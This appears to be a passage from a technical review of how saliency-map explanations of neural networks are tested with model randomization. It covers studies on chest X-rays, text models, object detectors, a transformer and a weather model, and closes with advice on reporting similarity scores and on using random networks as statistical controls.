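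The dataset can matter as much as the task. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether AI models can stand in for human participants, cites human results for LIME on two non-image datasets. People given the AI's prediction and a LIME explanation did worse than unaided people on one dataset and better on the other. Because people received the prediction and the explanation together, neither result shows what the explanation contributed.

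Müller found the most consistent benefits in detecting bugs and biases, the task for which Adebayo and colleagues had proposed the sanity checks. The evidence includes the experiment with huskies and wolves, both studies with planted bugs, and interviews with professional developers who use maps to form and test hypotheses about their networks. Of the three experiments, only the one with huskies and wolves had a model-free map as a control. In the interviews, developers who had found one apparent problem in a few maps tended to stop looking for others, a risk that no control map would remove.

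## The tests applied to medical scans, text and newer models

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used one X-ray of a hand to warn that a saliency map from a random network can look medically convincing. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) followed this up with experiments on two large collections of chest X-rays. Adebayo was a co-author, and *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* published the paper in 2021.

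### Locating disease in chest X-rays

Arun and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network to detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in X-rays and another to detect pneumonia. The pneumothorax collection has 10,675 X-rays, some of which show the condition, with an outline around the affected area. The pneumonia collection has 14,863 X-rays, with boxes around signs of the disease. The researchers then applied eight saliency methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients with and without smoothing, GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and XRAI. XRAI builds on Integrated Gradients but scores whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

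Researchers testing saliency methods on medical scans judged each method by four criteria. Its maps should mark the diseased area and change when random weights replace the learned ones. The maps should stay similar when the same architecture is trained again (repeatability) or a different architecture is trained on the same data (reproducibility).

To measure localization, Arun and colleagues treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel lies in the diseased region. Lowering the threshold for a positive prediction captures more of this region (higher recall), but usually also more healthy tissue (lower precision). The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect map. For random scores, it roughly equals the diseased share of the image, so it is low when lesions are small.

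An average mask, the mean of all the outlines or boxes in the training and validation images, served as a control. It is the same for every patient and uses neither the network nor the patient's X-ray.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients with smoothing (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

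XRAI was the only method that significantly outperformed the average mask. For pneumothorax, GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did about as well as the mask, and the other four methods did significantly worse.

The average mask is harder to beat than an edge filter because it contains information from the people who marked the disease. The lungs are in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a typical location is often a good guess. A faithful map can score lower than the average mask if the classifier uses evidence from outside the marked area. Arun and colleagues cite the chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax and which may lie mostly outside that area. In the benchmark with artificial brain lesions, the researchers had at least chosen what separated the classes. The results therefore support the advice to train a detection or segmentation network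 if the goal is to find the disease, but they are weaker evidence about whether the maps explain the classifier.

Comparing the maps of a trained network with those of a random one is more informative than a similarity score, because it shows whether a map loses useful information along with the learned weights. For pneumothorax, the trained network's maps located the disease significantly better with every method except the two smoothed ones, which showed no difference. For pneumonia, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation also showed no difference, and the two smoothed methods located the disease better when the network was random. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), a short paper on the pneumonia data, also examines how localization changes after label randomization.

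### A separate threshold for each method

For the model randomization test, Arun and colleagues randomized the weights of Inception v3 from the output layer down and compared the maps by SSIM, keeping the signs of the scores. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, they set a threshold for passing. They took 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, computed the SSIM between the two maps in each pair, and averaged the results. A method passed if the SSIM between its original map and the map from the fully random network was below this average. In other words, randomizing the network had to change the map more than switching to another patient did on average.

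| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after randomization | Threshold | Pneumonia: SSIM after randomization | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| Integrated Gradients with smoothing | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| GradCAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
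| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided GradCAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

Five methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. For pneumothorax, the gradient failed and Guided Backpropagation passed, which reverses the best-known finding of 2018. Both results could easily have gone the other way, because the gradient missed its threshold by 0.011 (standard deviation 0.046) and Guided Backpropagation passed by 0.004 (standard deviation 0.076).

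Guided Backpropagation also passed only once the randomization reached the lowest layer. Its SSIM stayed above the threshold until then, as one would expect of a method that depends almost entirely on the lower layers. Readers can't see this in a table that reports only the fully random network.

Setting a threshold for each method is an improvement, because smooth maps have a high SSIM even when they show different patients. XRAI's threshold, for example, is more than twice the gradient's. However, the threshold comes from pairs of different X-rays, while the test compares two maps of the same X-ray. With Integrated Gradients, both maps contain the outlines of the patient's ribs and lungs. A fairer threshold would come from multiplying the same X-ray by random numbers, as Sundararajan and Taly did with digits.

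XRAI clearly fails on both collections, and Arun and colleagues describe it as invariant to the trained weights. Their localization results contradict this, because XRAI's maps located both diseases significantly better with the trained network than with the random one. XRAI divides the image into regions before scoring them. The region borders come from the image and can keep the SSIM high even if the scores change.

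### Maps from networks trained twice

XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.643 between the maps of two separately trained networks for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, at 0.176 and 0.270. With a different architecture, DenseNet-121, XRAI's similarity fell to 0.487 and 0.754. Arun and colleagues compared these values with those for networks trained to locate the disease. The outputs of two separately trained networks of this kind had an SSIM of 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia.

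The pneumothorax values look worse next to the thresholds from the randomization test. XRAI maps of the same X-ray from two trained networks were hardly more alike (0.643) than one network's maps of different X-rays (0.631). With SmoothGrad, the two networks' maps of the same X-ray were less alike than one network's maps of different X-rays (0.176 against 0.314). A doctor using an updated classifier could see a quite different map for the same patient, even if the diagnosis stayed the same.

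It is less clear that a saliency method should be repeatable. Two equally accurate networks can use different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. Arun and colleagues concede that nothing requires explanations to agree across models. An edge filter would be perfectly repeatable and reproducible because it ignores the network, so repeatability counts in a method's favour only if the method also responds to the weights. The networks trained to locate disease are also a questionable standard, because their training labels specify what the output should look like.

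### Later work in radiology

Later researchers have mostly examined whether maps locate the disease. A study of glaucoma diagnosis, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, summarizes a comparison of seven methods on chest X-rays. GradCAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 GradCAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The cause is unclear, because the network itself may have relied on other slices. A comparison with maps from a network with random weights would at least have shown whether training had moved the highlights towards the lesion.

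Doctors may also like a map that does badly in the tests. Arun and colleagues cite a survey in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly. The systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* found that explainability dominates research on responsible AI in this field, while comparatively few studies examine clinical trust. It advises doctors to treat heatmaps as support for a decision, not as proof that a model is safe.

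### Why the picture disappears in text

Saliency maps for text assign a score to each word or part of a word. BERT's maps were more sensitive to random weights, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues attributed this to scores cancelling out within each word.

A short calculation shows when this cancelling removes the influence of the input. Let $x_{w,d}$ be the $d$-th number that represents word $w$, measured from the baseline input, and let $g_{w,d}$ be the corresponding average gradient. The word's score is

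$$e_w = \sum_d x_{w,d}\, g_{w,d}$$

If the gradients of a random network are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, a word's score has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma \lVert x_w \rVert$. The only property of the input in this formula is the length of the word's vector, so if all words have vectors of similar length, none stands out and their ranking is random. The formula also applies to a pixel in a greyscale image, but there the length is the pixel's brightness, which varies a lot, so the picture remains visible in the saliency map.

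For images, Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed the maps without multiplying by the input. The SSIM between the maps of the trained and randomized networks was then almost half as high. They recommend that users compare their maps with and without this multiplication. The comparison takes little effort and shows how much of the visible pattern comes from the image itself.

The median rank correlation between maps from before and after randomization was close to zero for both text and images, although the correlations varied more for text. The maps for text also changed after label randomization, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues show this only with examples.

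Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that a map predicts when the input is disturbed and the actual change. With Integrated Gradients on images, infidelity was 2.8 for the trained network. It fell to 0.06 when the last layer was random and rose to more than 12 million with more random layers. They interpret the rise as a loss of trustworthiness, since random weights probably make the network's output less smooth. But infidelity also grows with the size of the output, which random weights can shrink or inflate, so the initial 44-fold fall need not mean that the map became more faithful.

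Saliency methods for text can also be tested against a known answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which Bastings and colleagues insert certain words into the training texts as a shortcut to the label, verify that the model uses them, and check whether a saliency method ranks them near the top. This resembles the experiments with planted watermarks.

### Object detectors

An object detector names each object in an image and draws a box around it. A saliency map can therefore explain either the name or one of the box's coordinates. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three detectors. They randomized the weights starting at the output end and compared the maps for 15 photographs.

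Padmanabhan and colleagues computed SSIM and also rated the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random detector's map looked like an edge image, changed its texture or contained artifacts. All four methods scored 7 with the detector EfficientDet-D0 and 5 with an older one, SSD. With Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. They conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method.

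That conclusion is too strong for Guided Backpropagation. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the method computes the plain gradient there, and its good score is a result for the plain gradient. The result still confirms that passing or failing depends on both the method and the architecture.

When the weights of Faster R-CNN were random, its Guided Backpropagation maps turned into a checkerboard pattern. The pattern shifted across the image, but the SSIM stayed high because one checkerboard resembles another. An artifact of the architecture can therefore produce a high SSIM, as can smoothness or shared black areas.

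Padmanabhan and colleagues set no threshold for passing, and their verdicts conflict. They write that all saliency methods pass the model randomization test because the maps change, but also that the detector Faster R-CNN fails it. They conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, although they ran the label randomization test only on a version of SSD. For that test, they used sonar images of underwater rubbish and trained one copy of the detector with random labels and inaccurate boxes. The maps changed for every method, but for some classes of object only their strength and texture changed. They therefore suggest testing each class separately, and an average over all images would not be a substitute.

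### Three scores for one method

*Hidden Monotonicity* introduces several saliency methods that split a trained network into two networks with no negative weights, whose difference equals the original output. One of them, SplitLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the split network. Another, SplitCAM, combines feature maps with gradients, much as GradCAM does. After randomizing the last three layers of VGG-16, the researchers computed three similarity scores, including the signed rank correlation:

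| Method | HOG | Rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (layer 7) | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| DeconvNet | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitCAM (layer 12) | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.202 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

SplitLRP's rank correlation of 1.000 means that the pixels kept practically the same order, so the three random layers had almost no effect on what the map highlights. SSIM alone makes SplitLRP seem more sensitive to the weights than DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients.

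A change in strength could produce this combination. If the second map is the first one multiplied by a positive number $k$, the rank correlation is exactly 1. The SSIM, ignoring its two small constants, is

$$\Big(\frac{2k}{1 + k^2}\Big)^2$$

For $k = 0.4$, this is 0.48. So a map that only became fainter could appear to have changed a lot, unless the researchers rescaled both maps before comparing them.

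*Hidden Monotonicity* identifies exploding gradients as the reason SplitLRP is insensitive to weight randomization. Another likely cause is that products of non-negative matrices converge to a rank-1 matrix, as Sixt and colleagues proved, so only the map's strength would change.

The choice of score also affects whether the results support the paper's claim that SplitCAM depends on the weights more strongly than all existing methods. The SSIM results do, but Integrated Gradients changed more than nearly every version of SplitCAM when measured by rank correlation, and the gradient changed far more than any version when measured by HOG.

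### A transformer that passes

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* proposes an image classifier whose logits are sums of contributions from small patches of the image. The saliency map displays these contributions. When the network was randomized from the output down, correlations with the original map fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. The researchers infer that the map highlights the regions the model uses.

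The test can't show that much, and the architecture is better evidence for this map because the patches' scores add up to the logit. But attention can make the size of one patch's contribution depend on the other patches, so a patch's score may not equal the effect of removing it.

The researchers also averaged absolute correlations, which average above zero even for unrelated maps. For two maps with $n$ independent random scores each, the average absolute correlation is about $0.8/\sqrt{n-1}$, or 0.06 for 196 patches. Neighbouring patches usually have similar scores, which reduces the effective number of independent scores. With only 16 independent regions, the average would be 0.21. Readers can compare a plateau with this lower limit to judge whether any similarity remains.

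### A weather model with five random seeds

A study of a weather model provides such a lower limit. In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) present a tool for viewing saliency maps of Aurora, a large neural network that forecasts the weather. A map might show which parts of the current temperature field affect the humidity forecast for the Alps. They checked four saliency methods on three forecasts, for the Alps, the North Atlantic and the tropical Pacific. For each forecast, they replaced all of Aurora's weights with five different sets of random values, giving each method 15 runs.

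Maps from Integrated Gradients and from two methods that hide parts of the input became nearly constant in all 15 runs. Gradient maps did so in 10 runs, and their average correlation with the original maps was 0.009. Koprolin and colleagues report that the correlations were no higher than a baseline calibrated with spatial noise. They also randomized the network in stages from output to input, using two sets of random values. The maps collapsed completely only once the input layers were random.

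The result is clear, but the test was not very demanding. The gradient's strength fell to less than a thousandth of its original value, so the random network hardly responded to the weather, and any method that measures changes in the output must give a nearly blank map. A correlation with a constant map is undefined, and the paper reports a correlation only for the gradient. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the faint remains of the other maps still followed the input's pattern. Koprolin and colleagues say that passing is necessary for a map to be trustworthy but doesn't prove that it is scientifically valid.

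The most useful additional check concerns RISE, which hides random parts of the input and records how the prediction changes. Two RISE maps of the same trained network, made with different random masks, had an average correlation of only 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. With 32 masks, the maps vary so much that RISE would seem to pass the randomization test even if its underlying map did not depend on the network's weights.

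### What to report with a similarity score

A similarity score is easier to interpret alongside two reference values. The lower one is the similarity of maps that have only the method and, where possible, the image in common. The upper one is the similarity of maps that ought to agree, such as those from repeated runs of RISE on one network or, more loosely, from two networks trained in the same way. Arun and colleagues provide rough versions of both for XRAI on the pneumonia X-rays. The SSIM was 0.646 between maps of different X-rays and 0.836 between maps from two trained networks. After randomization it was 0.723, and saying that this is about 40 per cent of the way from the lower value to the upper one describes the result better than saying that XRAI failed.

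Researchers should also report at least one score based on the ranking of the pixels and one based on visible structure, since SSIM alone would have been misleading for SplitLRP. They should state whether they kept the signs of the values and how they scaled the maps. The order in which they randomized the layers and the stage at which similarity fell are equally important, since Guided Backpropagation passed on chest X-rays only after the last trained layer was randomized. Repeating the test with several sets of random weights shows whether the result was an accident of one set.

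None of the newer studies uses Smooth MPRT or Efficient MPRT, the proposed fixes to the test. Sarpong and Commey list the results of randomization tests separately from each method's mathematical properties, because the results depend on the implementation, the architecture and the data. This separation is sensible, but their table lists Integrated Gradients as passing the 2018 tests without qualification, although the result depended on the similarity score.

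### Random networks as controls for other tools

Researchers also use untrained networks to check tools other than saliency maps, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can name. Heap and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated procedure then described each feature in words and scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. The scores were broadly similar for random and trained models. A plausible reason is that a random model still turns different words into different activations, so a feature can respond reliably to a single word, and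 have an accurate description, even though the model has learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to interpretability research in general. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparently active brain regions when they did not correct for testing thousands of locations at once. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives, for which random networks are an obvious choice.

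A simple version of such a test takes the same measurement on a trained network and on $N$ random ones. If $k$ of the random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a good result for a network that is no different from the random ones is at most

$$\frac{k + 1}{N + 1}$$

Ranking a trained network against five random ones can't give a p-value below 1/6, or 17 per cent, even if the trained network beats them all. Reaching the usual 5 per cent takes 19 random networks. Arun and colleagues reported much smaller p-values when they compared localization in trained and random networks, but they seem to have used only one random network for each collection of X-rays. The difference they found would therefore probably hold for other patients, but their results don't establish whether it would hold for another set of random weights.
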